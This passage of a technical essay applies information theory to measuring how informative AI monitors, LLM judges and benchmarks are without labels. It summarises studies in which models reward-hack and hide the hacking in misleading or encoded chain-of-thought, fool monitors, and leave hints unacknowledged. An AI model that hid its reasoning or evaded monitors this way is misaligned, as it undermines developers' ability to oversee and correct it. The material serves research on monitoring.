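so the gap is never more than half a bit. It matters most for weak signals. At a correlation of 0.1, a copy carries 0.076 bits about the signal but only 0.007 bits about the other copy. Anyone who took the information between the copies for the information about the signal would understate it about tenfold.

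### Objections from electron microscopy

Microscopists still use this formula to judge three-dimensional reconstructions of molecules. In the standard method, described in *Reliable cryo-EM resolution estimation with modified Fourier shell correlation* (Penczek, 2020), they split their images at random into two halves, build a reconstruction from each and correlate the two at each level of detail. A correlation of 0.5 means that signal and noise are equally strong, and 0.91 means that the signal is about ten times as strong as the noise.

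van Heel and Schatz (2020), in *Information*, call the formula "fatally flawed". One of their complaints is that a correlation can be negative, while a ratio of two powers cannot. When there is no signal, the measured correlation fluctuates around zero, and the formula turns half of those fluctuations into meaningless negative ratios. They also object that the derivation drops the products of signal and noise, which are not zero in any actual pair of images. In a simulation where they knew the signal and both noises, these products fluctuated more than the product of the two noises did.

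Both complaints are right about finite samples, but neither refutes the formula. Under its assumptions, the true correlation is S/(S + N), which is never negative. The derivation only requires that the products of signal and noise average to zero over many repeats of an experiment, which van Heel and Schatz accept in their supplement. They object to treating each product as exactly zero in every sample.

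Sample size determines how much this matters. Suppose the true ratio is 0.1, so the true correlation is 0.091. With 100 independent data points, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.1 and is negative about 18% of the time. With 10,000 points, the estimated ratio falls between about 0.08 and 0.12 in 95% of samples.

Van Heel and Schatz also object to the original assumption that neighbouring data points are uncorrelated, which they say no properly sampled signal can satisfy. If they are right, a recording contains fewer independent points than its length suggests, and the margin of error is wider. This objection doesn't affect the formula itself either, because the derivation above doesn't involve comparing neighbouring points.

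Van Heel and Schatz accept that the formula might give reasonable values when the correlation is close to 1, but argue that it fails for weak signals. Radermacher and Ruiz (2019), in *On cross-correlations, averages and noise in electron microscopy*, had already tested a fairly weak signal. They made 400 artificial images with a true signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 and correlated every pair. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.333 at that ratio, and the average was 0.334. Estimating the ratio from each pair's correlation gave an average of 0.501.

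Another test used 462 real images of a protein complex. Comparing the images in pairs gave a ratio of 0.394, and comparing each image with the average of all the images gave 0.404. Nobody knows the true ratio for these images, so this test shows only that the two ways of using the method agree.

Simply putting a sample correlation r into the formula does give a biased estimate, as Bershad and Rockmore pointed out when they proposed an unbiased one. Frank and Al-Ali used a correction for n data points:

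SNR ≈ e^(−2/(n−3)) × (r/(1−r) + ½) − ½

For a sample correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate is 1. The correction lowers it to 0.63 with ten data points and to 0.97 with 100. Even the corrected estimate is sometimes negative when the signal is weak. When the true ratio is zero, an estimator that is right on average must give some negative estimates to balance the positive ones. Penczek avoids negative estimates by ignoring the sign of the correlation, and mentions setting them to zero as an alternative. Both methods make weak signals look slightly stronger than they are.

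The formula counts noise that the two copies share as signal, and a larger sample does not correct this. Penczek gives an example in which researchers routinely multiply both reconstructions by the same mask to remove the background. This puts the shape of the mask into both, so even two volumes of pure noise would appear to share a signal.

### Repeating a stimulus

The correlation method suits cases where the output is the signal plus noise. A neuron's output is a sequence of identical electrical pulses, or spikes, and we can't assume that it equals the stimulus plus noise. *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (Strong, Koberle and colleagues) measured how much such a sequence reveals about the stimulus without assuming anything about the neuron's code.

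They recorded from H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion, while an immobilised fly watched vertical stripes move randomly from side to side. They divided the recording into 3-millisecond bins and treated each string of successive bins as a "word", so a 30-millisecond window gave a word of ten bins. They calculated the total entropy of the response, H(R), from how often each word occurred over a long recording.

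Some of that entropy reflects the changing stimulus and some is noise. To measure the noise, the researchers showed the fly exactly the same movement many times. At any given moment in the sequence the stimulus was then the same on every repeat, so any variation in the words had to come from noise. Averaging the entropy of this variation over all moments gave H(R|S), where S now stands for the stimulus. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information:

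I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S)

The total variety in the neuron's output was 157 bits per second. About half of that, 78 bits per second or 1.8 bits per spike, was information about what the fly was seeing. Researchers still use this method. *Robust cone-mediated signaling persists late into rod photoreceptor degeneration* describes using it on cells in a degenerating retina, with 200 repeats of a ten-second random stimulus.

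Neither experiment needed labels, because the experimenters wanted to know about the stimulus, which they controlled. In the fly experiment, only the position of the stripes changed, so information about the stimulus was information about motion. If the brightness and colour of the pattern had also varied, the same calculation would have given the total information about motion, brightness and colour, without showing how much of it was about motion.

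### Running a monitor more than once

A developer can treat the transcript as the stimulus and run the monitor on it several times. Many monitors are language models that choose their words partly at random, so their verdicts on one transcript may differ between runs. The average entropy of the verdict on a fixed transcript is H(M|X), and subtracting it from the total gives

I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X)

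By the data processing inequality, this is an upper limit on what the verdict reveals about the truth:

I(T;M) ≤ I(X;M) ≤ H(M)

Repeated runs therefore improve on the upper limit from the alarm rate, and they require no labels.

Two runs per transcript are enough for a usable figure. Suppose the monitor flags a particular transcript with probability q on each run. Two independent runs then disagree with probability 2q(1−q). The entropy of the verdict, h(q), is always at least 4q(1−q), which is twice the chance of disagreement. Averaging over all transcripts, and writing D for the share on which the two runs disagree, gives

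I(T;M) ≤ H(M) − 2D

In the running case, suppose the monitor always flags 300 of the 10,000 transcripts, flags another 570 on half of its runs, and never flags the rest. Its alarm rate is still 5.85%. Two runs disagree on half of the 570 transcripts, so D is 2.85%, and the upper limit falls from 0.32 to 0.26 bits. This is still about eight times the information the monitor provides.

The improvement is greater for an erratic monitor. If an alarm goes off at random 10% of the time, whatever the transcript, its entropy on a fixed transcript is the same as over all transcripts, so I(X;M) is zero. Repeated runs can therefore rule out a perfect monitor here, which the alarm rate alone could not do.

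But this works only if the alarm is random from run to run. Suppose a rule instead uses a fixed formula to compute a number from each transcript's text, and flags the transcript if the number ends in 7. This rule also flags about 10% of transcripts, and its flags are unrelated to cheating. Yet it gives a transcript the same verdict on every run, so H(M|X) is zero and the upper limit returns to 0.469 bits.

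For any deterministic monitor, I(X;M) equals H(M), and repeated runs add no information beyond the alarm rate. The developer can raise I(X;M) without improving the monitor by fixing the random seed or lowering the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which language models used as judges gave the same verdict on more than 95% of repeats at temperature 0 and on as few as 70% at temperature 1. For a judge that gives each of two verdicts half the time, 95% agreement between runs gives an upper limit of 0.9 bits, and 70% agreement gives 0.4 bits. The judge might be better at temperature 0, but the higher limit isn't evidence of that.

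The same problem affects the correlation method. Suppose a monitor scores the severity of misconduct, and its scores vary for three independent reasons. True severity contributes a variance of 1. Transcript features unrelated to severity, such as length, contribute 3. Random variation between runs contributes 1. Two runs share the first two parts, so their correlation is (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8, and the formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. The real ratio is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, because the variance from those unrelated features is also noise when the goal is to measure severity.

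If the parts of the score due to severity, length and random variation are all normally distributed, the score carries 1.16 bits about the part that the transcript determines (severity and length together) and only 0.16 bits about severity alone. Averaging thousands of runs would remove the random variation but not the effect of length, so the information about severity would rise only to 0.21 bits.

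### Consistent judges that are wrong

Researchers have found this gap between repeatability and accuracy in language models that grade other models' answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
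| Answers given the same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score relative to humans, points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Both judges do poorly against the human scores, and LLaMA does worse. A developer who knew only the first row would think that both were excellent and that LLaMA was the better one. The answers all came from GPT-2, a very small model, but the judges' poor correlation with people is unlikely to be due to the answers being about equally bad. The human scorers had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so they evidently saw clear differences between answers that the judges missed.

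Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including several leading models from early 2026, for position bias, a repeatable error in which a judge favours an answer because it comes first or second. Each judge chose the better of two answers to the same question and saw every pair in both orders. The researchers point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Of the 16 judges tested for both consistency and bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability above 0.95 and a strong preference for one position.

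All of these tests ran at temperature 0, which favours repeatability. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports much less consistent judges on MT-Bench, the question set Norman and colleagues used to measure position bias. The most consistent judge there, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Presenting the answers in both orders reveals more than an exact repeat, because it tests whether the order affects the judge's choice, which it shouldn't. Over both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. If ties are set aside, a judge that always chose the same answer in both orders would choose each position exactly half the time. Qwen 3 8B's choice must therefore have depended on the order in at least 38% of pairs.

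This gives a tighter upper limit on mutual information. If the developer shows each pair in a random order, this judge's preference is random, with even odds, for at least 38% of pairs, and each of those pairs contributes a full bit of entropy. The verdict can therefore carry at most about 0.62 bits about which answer is better. Rerunning a deterministic judge on the same pairs in the same order would leave the limit at 1 bit if it preferred each answer equally often.

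A developer can do the same with a monitor for cheating by renaming variables in a transcript, reformatting it or rewording the monitor's instructions. Each change that affects the verdict reveals a repeatable error and lowers the upper limit. But the developer has to think of the change and be sure it does not affect whether the agent cheated. If the verdict also depends on an irrelevant detail that nobody thinks to vary, the monitor will still look better than it is.

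### Signal and noise in evaluations

An evaluation's score, usually the average over many questions, also varies for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two sources of this variation. *Prediction noise* arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs, and *data noise* arises because the questions are only a sample of those that could have been asked. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

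Suppose two models each score 50% on 500 questions. One has an even chance of answering each question correctly. The other always answers the same 250 correctly and fails the rest. If the developer runs the evaluation again on the same questions, the first model's score will typically move by about 2.2 percentage points, and the second model's will not move. With a fresh sample of 500 similar questions, both scores will typically move by about 2.2 points. Repeating the evaluation on the same questions would therefore give the false impression that the second model's score was exact.

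The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has developed a signal-to-noise ratio as a practical tool for choosing *benchmarks*, the standard evaluations developers use to compare models. Training a large model is expensive, so developers try out different sets of training data on small models and hope that the best set for a small model is also the best for a large one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines which benchmarks allow results from small models to reliably predict the best set for a large one.

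The *signal* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models of similar size, divided by the average score. The *noise* is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of its training, measured as the standard deviation of the scores of its last few checkpoints (saved versions of the model), divided by their average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

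Fluctuation between checkpoints is cheap to measure, since it requires no extra training. To see whether it could stand in for other kinds of noise, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of their training data. Benchmarks with more noise of either kind also had more noise between final checkpoints, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for.)

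The main test used models trained on 25 different sets of data. For each pair of data sets, the researchers checked whether a benchmark ranked the two small models in the same order as the two models with a billion parameters. The share of pairs ranked in the same order is the benchmark's *decision accuracy*. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with an R² of 0.63, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. In a separate test, the researchers used small models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. The predictions tended to be worse on noisier benchmarks.

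Heineman and colleagues also used the ratio to improve benchmarks. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, covers 57 subjects, and the best 16 gave a higher ratio than the full set. They also tried replacing the share of correct answers with a measure of how well the model predicts the text of a correct answer written by a person. The table shows the effect of this replacement on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark (MBPP). Decision accuracy is for models with 150 million parameters.

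| Benchmark | Ratio before | Ratio after | Decision accuracy before | Decision accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 93% |
| Minerva MATH | not given | not given | 51% | 90% |

With the original scoring, small models' results on the two mathematics benchmarks were about as useful as a coin toss for choosing training data. The new scoring made them useful to developers making that choice.

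This ratio divides a range by a standard deviation, whereas the S/N of the Gaussian channel divides one variance by another, so putting this ratio into ½ log₂(1 + SNR) would not give a number of bits. The ratio also depends on which models the researchers compare, much as mutual information depends on the base rate. Adding one very weak model to the group would widen the range and raise the signal, even if the questions stayed the same.

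More importantly, the ratio measures how clearly a benchmark separates models, whether or not they differ in the property the benchmark is meant to measure. Decision accuracy has the same limitation, because it compares a benchmark's ranking of small models with the same benchmark's ranking of larger ones. Suppose an evaluation meant to measure deception actually measured answer length. If some training data reliably produced longer answers at every model size, the evaluation could have a high ratio and high decision accuracy while revealing nothing about deception. A milder form of this concern applies to the new scoring of the mathematics benchmarks, since a model may become better at predicting the text of a solution without becoming better at solving problems.

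A low ratio is easier to interpret. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of Ai2 models, describes how the developers used the ratio to choose benchmarks. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models in training mostly alternated between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. CruxEval, which asks models to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, was too noisy to include in their average score, but they reported it separately because they considered the skill relevant and no other benchmark in the set measured it.

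## Checking whether the reasoning a monitor reads contains the answer

The data processing inequality sets a second limit, in addition to the one from repeated runs. A verdict cannot contain more information about the truth than the material the monitor reads. This matters for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, because the model can leave out what the monitor is looking for.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes tests in which reasoning models received misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither its reasoning nor its answer acknowledged the hint.

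In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with rewards that conflicted with the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes threefold, while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. When the training prompts also described what the reward favoured, the models wrote about it openly and monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the metric. This suggests that much of the failure came from the reasoning rather than the monitor.

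### How much reading the reasoning can help

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, analyse the problem with four variables. X is now the prompt alone instead of the whole transcript, Z is the reasoning, O is the output and Y is the attribute that the monitor looks for, such as whether the output cheats. Y takes the place of T. The model writes Z after reading X and writes O after both, and Y depends only on the prompt and the output:

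X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y

The monitor reads X and Z but not O. This set-up suits questions about what the model did, but may not suit questions about the model itself, such as whether it knew it was being tested.

The *uplift*, δ, is the accuracy gained from reading the reasoning. It compares an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. Each knows all the relevant probabilities and names the most likely value of Y. The uplift is never negative, and it has an upper limit:

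δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

Here I(Y;Z|X) is the information, in nats, that the reasoning provides about the attribute beyond what the prompt provides.

The proof compares the probabilities of each value of Y before and after the monitor reads the reasoning. At either point, an ideal monitor's chance of being right is the highest of those probabilities, which cannot rise by more than the sum of their absolute changes. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average of D over all prompts and reasoning equals I(Y;Z|X), and the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average.

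If the reasoning provides 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) of information about cheating, the uplift is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. We can halve this limit because probabilities sum to 1. A rise in one probability requires equal falls elsewhere, so we need only half the sum of the changes in the proof. The limit becomes √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), or 10 percentage points in this example.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. If the prompt leaves an even chance of cheating, the reasoning must provide at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

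However, accuracy is a poor measure when cheating is rare. Suppose the reasoning is as informative as the verdict in the running case, with a base rate of 1%. Even the more suspicious kind of reasoning raises the probability of cheating only to 15.4%, so the ideal monitor still answers "no cheating" every time. The uplift is zero, although the reasoning removes 41% of the uncertainty. So while positive uplift requires I(Y;Z|X) to be positive, the reasoning can be informative even when uplift is zero.

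Some developers measure a form of uplift and publish the results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report how well monitors detect problems from actions alone, from reasoning alone and from both. OpenAI has included such results in its system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish similar results, but the three companies use different tasks and metrics, which makes them hard to compare.

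### A quantity that needs no labels

Calculating I(Y;Z|X) requires labels for Y. But a developer can observe both the reasoning and the output, so Anwar and colleagues turn to I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning provides about the output beyond the prompt. The two quantities are related by

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

To derive this, split the information that O and Y jointly share with Z in two ways:

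I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X) = I(O;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|O,X)

The last term is zero, because once we know the prompt and the output, the reasoning adds nothing about Y.

Neither term in the decomposition can be negative, so I(Y;Z|X) cannot exceed I(O;Z|X). If the reasoning provides no information about the output, it provides none about any attribute of the output, and the uplift is zero. A positive I(O;Z|X) is therefore necessary for uplift but not sufficient, because the information may all concern details unrelated to Y.

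For example, suppose that an agent answers a prompt with a program in one of eight equally likely designs. Whatever the design, there is an even chance that the program cheats by hard-coding the answers to the tests. In its reasoning, the agent names the design but never mentions hard-coding. The reasoning provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the output:

I(O;Z|X) = 0 + 3 = 3 bits

None of this is about cheating, so even an ideal monitor is right only half the time. Suppose a different agent writes only whether it will hard-code the answers. Its reasoning provides just 1 bit about the output, but that bit is whether the agent cheats, so an ideal monitor is always right. Ranking the agents by I(O;Z|X) would put the first agent on top, even though it is impossible to monitor.

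### Why a real monitor does worse than an ideal one

Even if the reasoning contains the information, a real monitor may fail to use it. The ideal monitor calculates the probability of cheating by applying the true labelling rule, g(Y|X,o), to every output o that the model might write after this reasoning, then averaging the results, weighted by the correct output probabilities, π(o|X,Z). A real monitor has only its own expectation of the output, q, and its own labelling rule, v.

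The *information gap* is the average KL divergence from π to q, and measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do after this reasoning. It would be large if the model reasoned in a private code. The *elicitation error* is the average divergence from g to v, and measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it knew what the output was. Anwar and colleagues prove that

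loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

If each is 0.01 nats, the real monitor's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the ideal monitor's. The bound is useless if the monitor assigns zero probability to something that happens, because the divergence is then infinite.

One of their experiments shows how much a monitor's judgement matters. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a monitor on 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems, half of which exploited a flaw in the scoring. With the original instructions, it wrongly flagged 53.1% of the honest solutions. Instructions that described the flaw and listed legitimate techniques reduced this to 13.4%, although the solutions, and so the information available to the monitor, were the same.

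A monitor built from the same model that wrote the reasoning has no information gap if it predicts outputs with that model's own probabilities, although it may still judge them badly. For any other monitor, a developer could in principle estimate the gap without labels by comparing the probabilities that the monitor and the model that wrote the reasoning assign to actual outputs. Measuring the elicitation error requires the true labelling rule, which a developer without labels doesn't have.

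These losses also explain why reading the reasoning can help at all. Y depends only on the prompt and the output here, so an ideal monitor would do at least as well from the output as from the reasoning. But a limited monitor may detect a plan to hard-code answers much more easily than it detects hard-coding in a long program.

### Estimating the information from 16 samples

To estimate I(O;Z|X), Anwar and colleagues have the model answer each prompt 16 times, which gives 16 pairs of reasoning and output. For each output oᵢ, they calculate its probability after its own reasoning zᵢ and compare this with its average probability after all 16 pieces of reasoning:

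Îᵢ = ln π(oᵢ|x,zᵢ) − ln [ (1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|x,zₖ) ]

The estimate is zero if an output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, and high if the output is likely only after its own reasoning.

Suppose each of the eight designs in the earlier example appears twice among the 16 samples. Each program has a probability of 1/2 after reasoning that names its design and 0 after any other reasoning. Two of the 16 pieces of reasoning name its design, so its average probability across all 16 is 1/16. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/16 is 8, so the estimate is ln 8 = 2.08 nats, or 3 bits, even though the reasoning contains nothing about cheating.

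In expectation, the estimate is a lower bound on the true value, and with 16 samples it cannot exceed ln 16 = 2.77 nats. Anwar and colleagues divide it by the length of the output so that the reward does not favour long outputs. The division makes their published figures too small to use directly in the uplift formula.

On the mathematics task, several of the average estimates are negative, although mutual information cannot be. The estimator above also has a non-negative expectation if the outputs are sampled from the same probabilities that the formula uses. Two possible causes are the division by length, which gives short outputs more weight, and the high sampling temperature of 1.2, which may not match the temperature used to calculate the probabilities. Changes in the estimate may still be meaningful, but its value is not a reliable measurement of mutual information in nats.

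### Training with the estimate as a reward

Anwar and colleagues used the estimate to train models to reason more openly. Each of their three tasks had a flaw that a model could exploit:

- **Python:** The model saw two tests for a short programming problem and earned the reward by passing them. A hidden third test revealed whether the solution was general.
- **Mathematics:** The scoring program accepted the correct answer or any negative number, and the instructions hinted that negative answers earned more.
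- **Lean:** The model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if it had lost the statement's meaning. A language model judged whether the meaning survived.

The trained models and the monitor were all versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The monitor read the prompt and the reasoning. The researchers compared four reward setups. The baseline used only the flawed *task reward*. Another run added a *monitor reward* for reasoning that the monitor did not flag, which pressured the model to hide its hacking. The remaining runs kept both rewards and added either the *information reward*, based on the estimate, or a *label reward* for reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict. The label reward requires the true labels, so it serves as an optimistic comparison.

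The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps. "Best constant answer" is the accuracy of a monitor that always gives the verdict that is correct more often.

| Task | Rewards | Information estimate, nats | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task | 0.002 | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Python | Task + monitor | 0.004 | 72.0% | 28.5% | 72.0% |
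| Python | Task + monitor + information | 0.030 | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Python | Task + monitor + label | 0.016 | 5.5% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Mathematics | Task | −0.116 | 99.1% | 31.9% | 99.1% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor | −0.160 | 96.9% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + information | 0.069 | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + label | −0.010 | 0.7% | 94.4% | 99.3% |
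| Lean | Task | 0.019 | 85.1% | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 0.023 | 98.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + information | 0.059 | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.2% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + label | 0.018 | 6.3% | 80.8% | 93.7% |

The monitor reward made the monitor much less accurate on every task. On mathematics and Lean, accuracy was already low under the task reward alone, so models can learn to reason misleadingly without any pressure to fool a monitor. In an earlier draft, Anwar and colleagues give an example from a run with the monitor reward. The model reached the answer 1/2 in its reasoning about a melting snowball problem but submitted −50, and the monitor judged the reasoning to be genuine.

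Adding the information reward greatly reduced hacking on all three tasks, without any labels. However, the resulting models solved fewer problems correctly than models trained on a reward without the flaw: 71% against 78% on Python, 19% against 24% on mathematics and 23% against 34% on Lean.

The rise in monitor accuracy is weaker evidence because it came partly from hacking becoming rare. When hacking is rare, a monitor that seldom flags anything is usually right. In 11 of the 12 rows, the monitor was less accurate than the best constant answer, and in the remaining row it was more accurate by less than one point. Such a monitor can still be useful, as in the running case, where the monitor is also less accurate than always answering "no cheating".

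The published figures leave the monitor's quality on Python almost undetermined. With 11.9% hacking and 88.9% accuracy, it could be catching 7% of hacks with no false alarms, or catching every hack and flagging 13% of honest solutions, so Youden's J could be anything from 0.07 to 0.87. On Lean, J is at most 0.34, even if the monitor caught every hack.

### High estimates that do not help the monitor

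A model could also raise the estimate by reasoning in a code that only it can decode, because the formula uses the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model that solved simple equations and earned an extra reward if the monitor predicted that its answer was wrong. They trained it five times with the information reward. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and reasoned clearly. In three, it partly succeeded in fooling the monitor, for example by writing mistakes in its reasoning that it then ignored. In the last, it developed heavily encoded reasoning. This produced by far the highest information estimate of any run, although the monitor rejected nearly all of the reasoning. The model also became much worse at solving the equations, which suggests that it could not yet reason well in such a code.

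A model can also raise the estimate more simply, by copying its output into its reasoning. After training with the information reward on Lean, the reasoning contained the complete output word for word in 53% of cases, compared with none after training on the reward without the flaw. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to drafting, since the model often wrote a candidate translation and sometimes revised it. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy only from 51.2% to 51.6%.

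A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was also told how the estimator worked and how to exploit it. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit it in only 1.1% of the model's responses.

### Grading the monitor and training the model

I(O;Z|X) measures a property of the model under observation and does not depend on the monitor's verdict, so replacing the monitor with a coin toss would not change its value. It is better suited to training a model to be easier to monitor than to grading a monitor.

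The estimate is also limited as a test of whether the reasoning contains enough information, because it is only a lower bound. A clearly positive value can confirm that the reasoning is informative about the output, which is necessary for a useful monitor but not sufficient. A value near zero does not let the developer rule out a useful monitor, since the true figure may be higher.

The Python results show that a low information estimate can be misleading. With the task reward alone, the hacking rate and the monitor's accuracy imply that the monitor caught at least 92% of hacks. With the monitor reward added, it caught at most 40%. But the information estimate was close to zero in both cases and did not fall. When a model nearly always hard-codes the answers, its outputs are easy to predict from the prompt alone. Even if the model writes openly that it will hard-code them, its reasoning adds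 little for an ideal monitor that already knows its habits. That reasoning would still be very useful to a developer who does not know them.

During training, the estimate sometimes followed the monitor's accuracy. With the task and monitor rewards, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93 on Python and 0.87 on mathematics. With the information reward added, it fell to 0.35 and 0.04 respectively. On Lean, the correlation was −0.1 without the information reward and −0.42 with it. A falling estimate may therefore be a useful warning that a model's reasoning is becoming less open, but a developer cannot convert it into an error rate.

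Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report the error rates directly in a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They took a model that had learned to hide its hacking on the Python task and trained it further with versions of the information reward. Some runs also penalised the model for changing what it did after a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

| Model | Hacks flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Youden's J |
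|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.4% | 2.9% | −0.02 |
| Information reward, no penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.34 |
| Information reward with penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.34 |

A control that rewarded the model only for longer reasoning raised the share of hacks flagged to just 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement. The monitor stayed the same, and its J rose from about zero to 0.34 because the model's reasoning and behaviour changed. A grade measured on one model may therefore not apply to the next. The researchers could calculate these grades only because hidden tests labelled every output.

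## Bounding informativeness from the agreement of two monitors

A monitor's alarm rate, its repeatability and the material it reads each set an upper limit on how much its verdicts can reveal about the truth, but a useless monitor can satisfy all of these limits. If the developer adds a second monitor whose errors are unrelated to the first's, the two sets of verdicts also give a lower limit, again without labels.

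### From agreement to a lower limit

Suppose a different model reads the same 10,000 transcripts, giving each transcript two verdicts, M1 and M2. The monitors are *conditionally independent* if, among transcripts with the same truth, knowing one verdict does not help predict the other. For example, the second monitor must flag the cheating that the first missed at the same rate as the cheating that the first caught. Two runs of one monitor fail this condition because they repeat the same mistakes. Two different monitors can also fail it if the same transcripts are hard for both.

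Under conditional independence, only the truth connects the verdicts, so they form a chain, M1 → T → M2. The data processing inequality applies to this chain just as it did to T → X → M, so

I(M1;M2) ≤ I(T;M1)

Exchanging the two monitors gives I(M1;M2) ≤ I(T;M2). The left-hand side involves only verdicts, so the developer can calculate it by counting how often both monitors flag a transcript, how often neither does, and how often each flags one alone. Each monitor must carry at least that much information about the truth. This lower bound greatly understates a good monitor's informativeness if the other monitor is weak, and it falls to zero if the other is useless.

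### Two monitors that agree on 82% of cases

Suppose that half the transcripts contain cheating and that each monitor errs on 10% of cheating transcripts and 10% of harmless ones. Both are right on 81% of transcripts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Out of 100 transcripts, they both flag 41, neither flags another 41, and each flags 9 that the other does not. Anyone who guesses one verdict from the other is wrong 18% of the time, so

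I(M1;M2) = 1 − h(0.18) = 0.32 bits

I(T;M1) = I(T;M2) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits

The developer can calculate the first figure from the 82% agreement and the alarm rates, which are all the developer sees. This figure is a lower bound, equal to about 60% of the information that each monitor actually provides. It is lower because both verdicts are noisy, so each carries less information about the other than about the truth.

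Turning the agreement into an error rate requires further assumptions. If the truth is balanced and both monitors have the same error rate e on both kinds of transcript, then

(1−e)² + e² = 0.82

which has the solutions e = (1 ± 0.8)/2, or 10% and 90%. Two monitors that are each wrong 90% of the time also agree on 82% of transcripts, because they usually make the same mistake. The developer needs some other reason to believe that the monitors are better than chance.

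### Why raw agreement misleads when alarms are rare

Two conditionally independent monitors with the error rates from the running case agree on 90.4% of transcripts when 1% contain cheating. This is higher than 82%, but two alarms that each go off at random on 5.85% of transcripts would agree on 89.0%, mostly because both would usually stay silent.

| | Balanced example | Running case | Random alarms | Monitors that never flag |
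|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.32 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| I(M1;M2), bits | 0.32 | 0.0083 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is clearer in the transcripts that both monitors flag. In the running example, both monitors flag about 106 of the 10,000 transcripts, while two random alarms would both flag about 34.

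Agreement beyond chance has a simple relation to the error rates. Under conditional independence, the probability that both monitors flag a transcript exceeds the chance value by

p(1−p)J₁J₂

where p is the base rate and J₁ and J₂ are the monitors' values of Youden's J. Agreement beyond chance is twice this, because the probability that neither monitor flags a transcript exceeds its chance value by the same amount. If the monitors are positively correlated, it also equals their total-variation mutual information. (The balanced example gives 0.32 on both measures only by coincidence.)

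How much the developer can certify depends on the measure of information. With Shannon's measure, the developer in the running case can certify 0.0083 of the 0.033 bits that each monitor provides, or about a quarter. With total-variation mutual information, the developer can certify 0.0143 out of 0.0168, or 85%. Under this second measure, the shared information equals one monitor's information about the truth multiplied by the absolute value of the other's J, so little is lost when both monitors are good.

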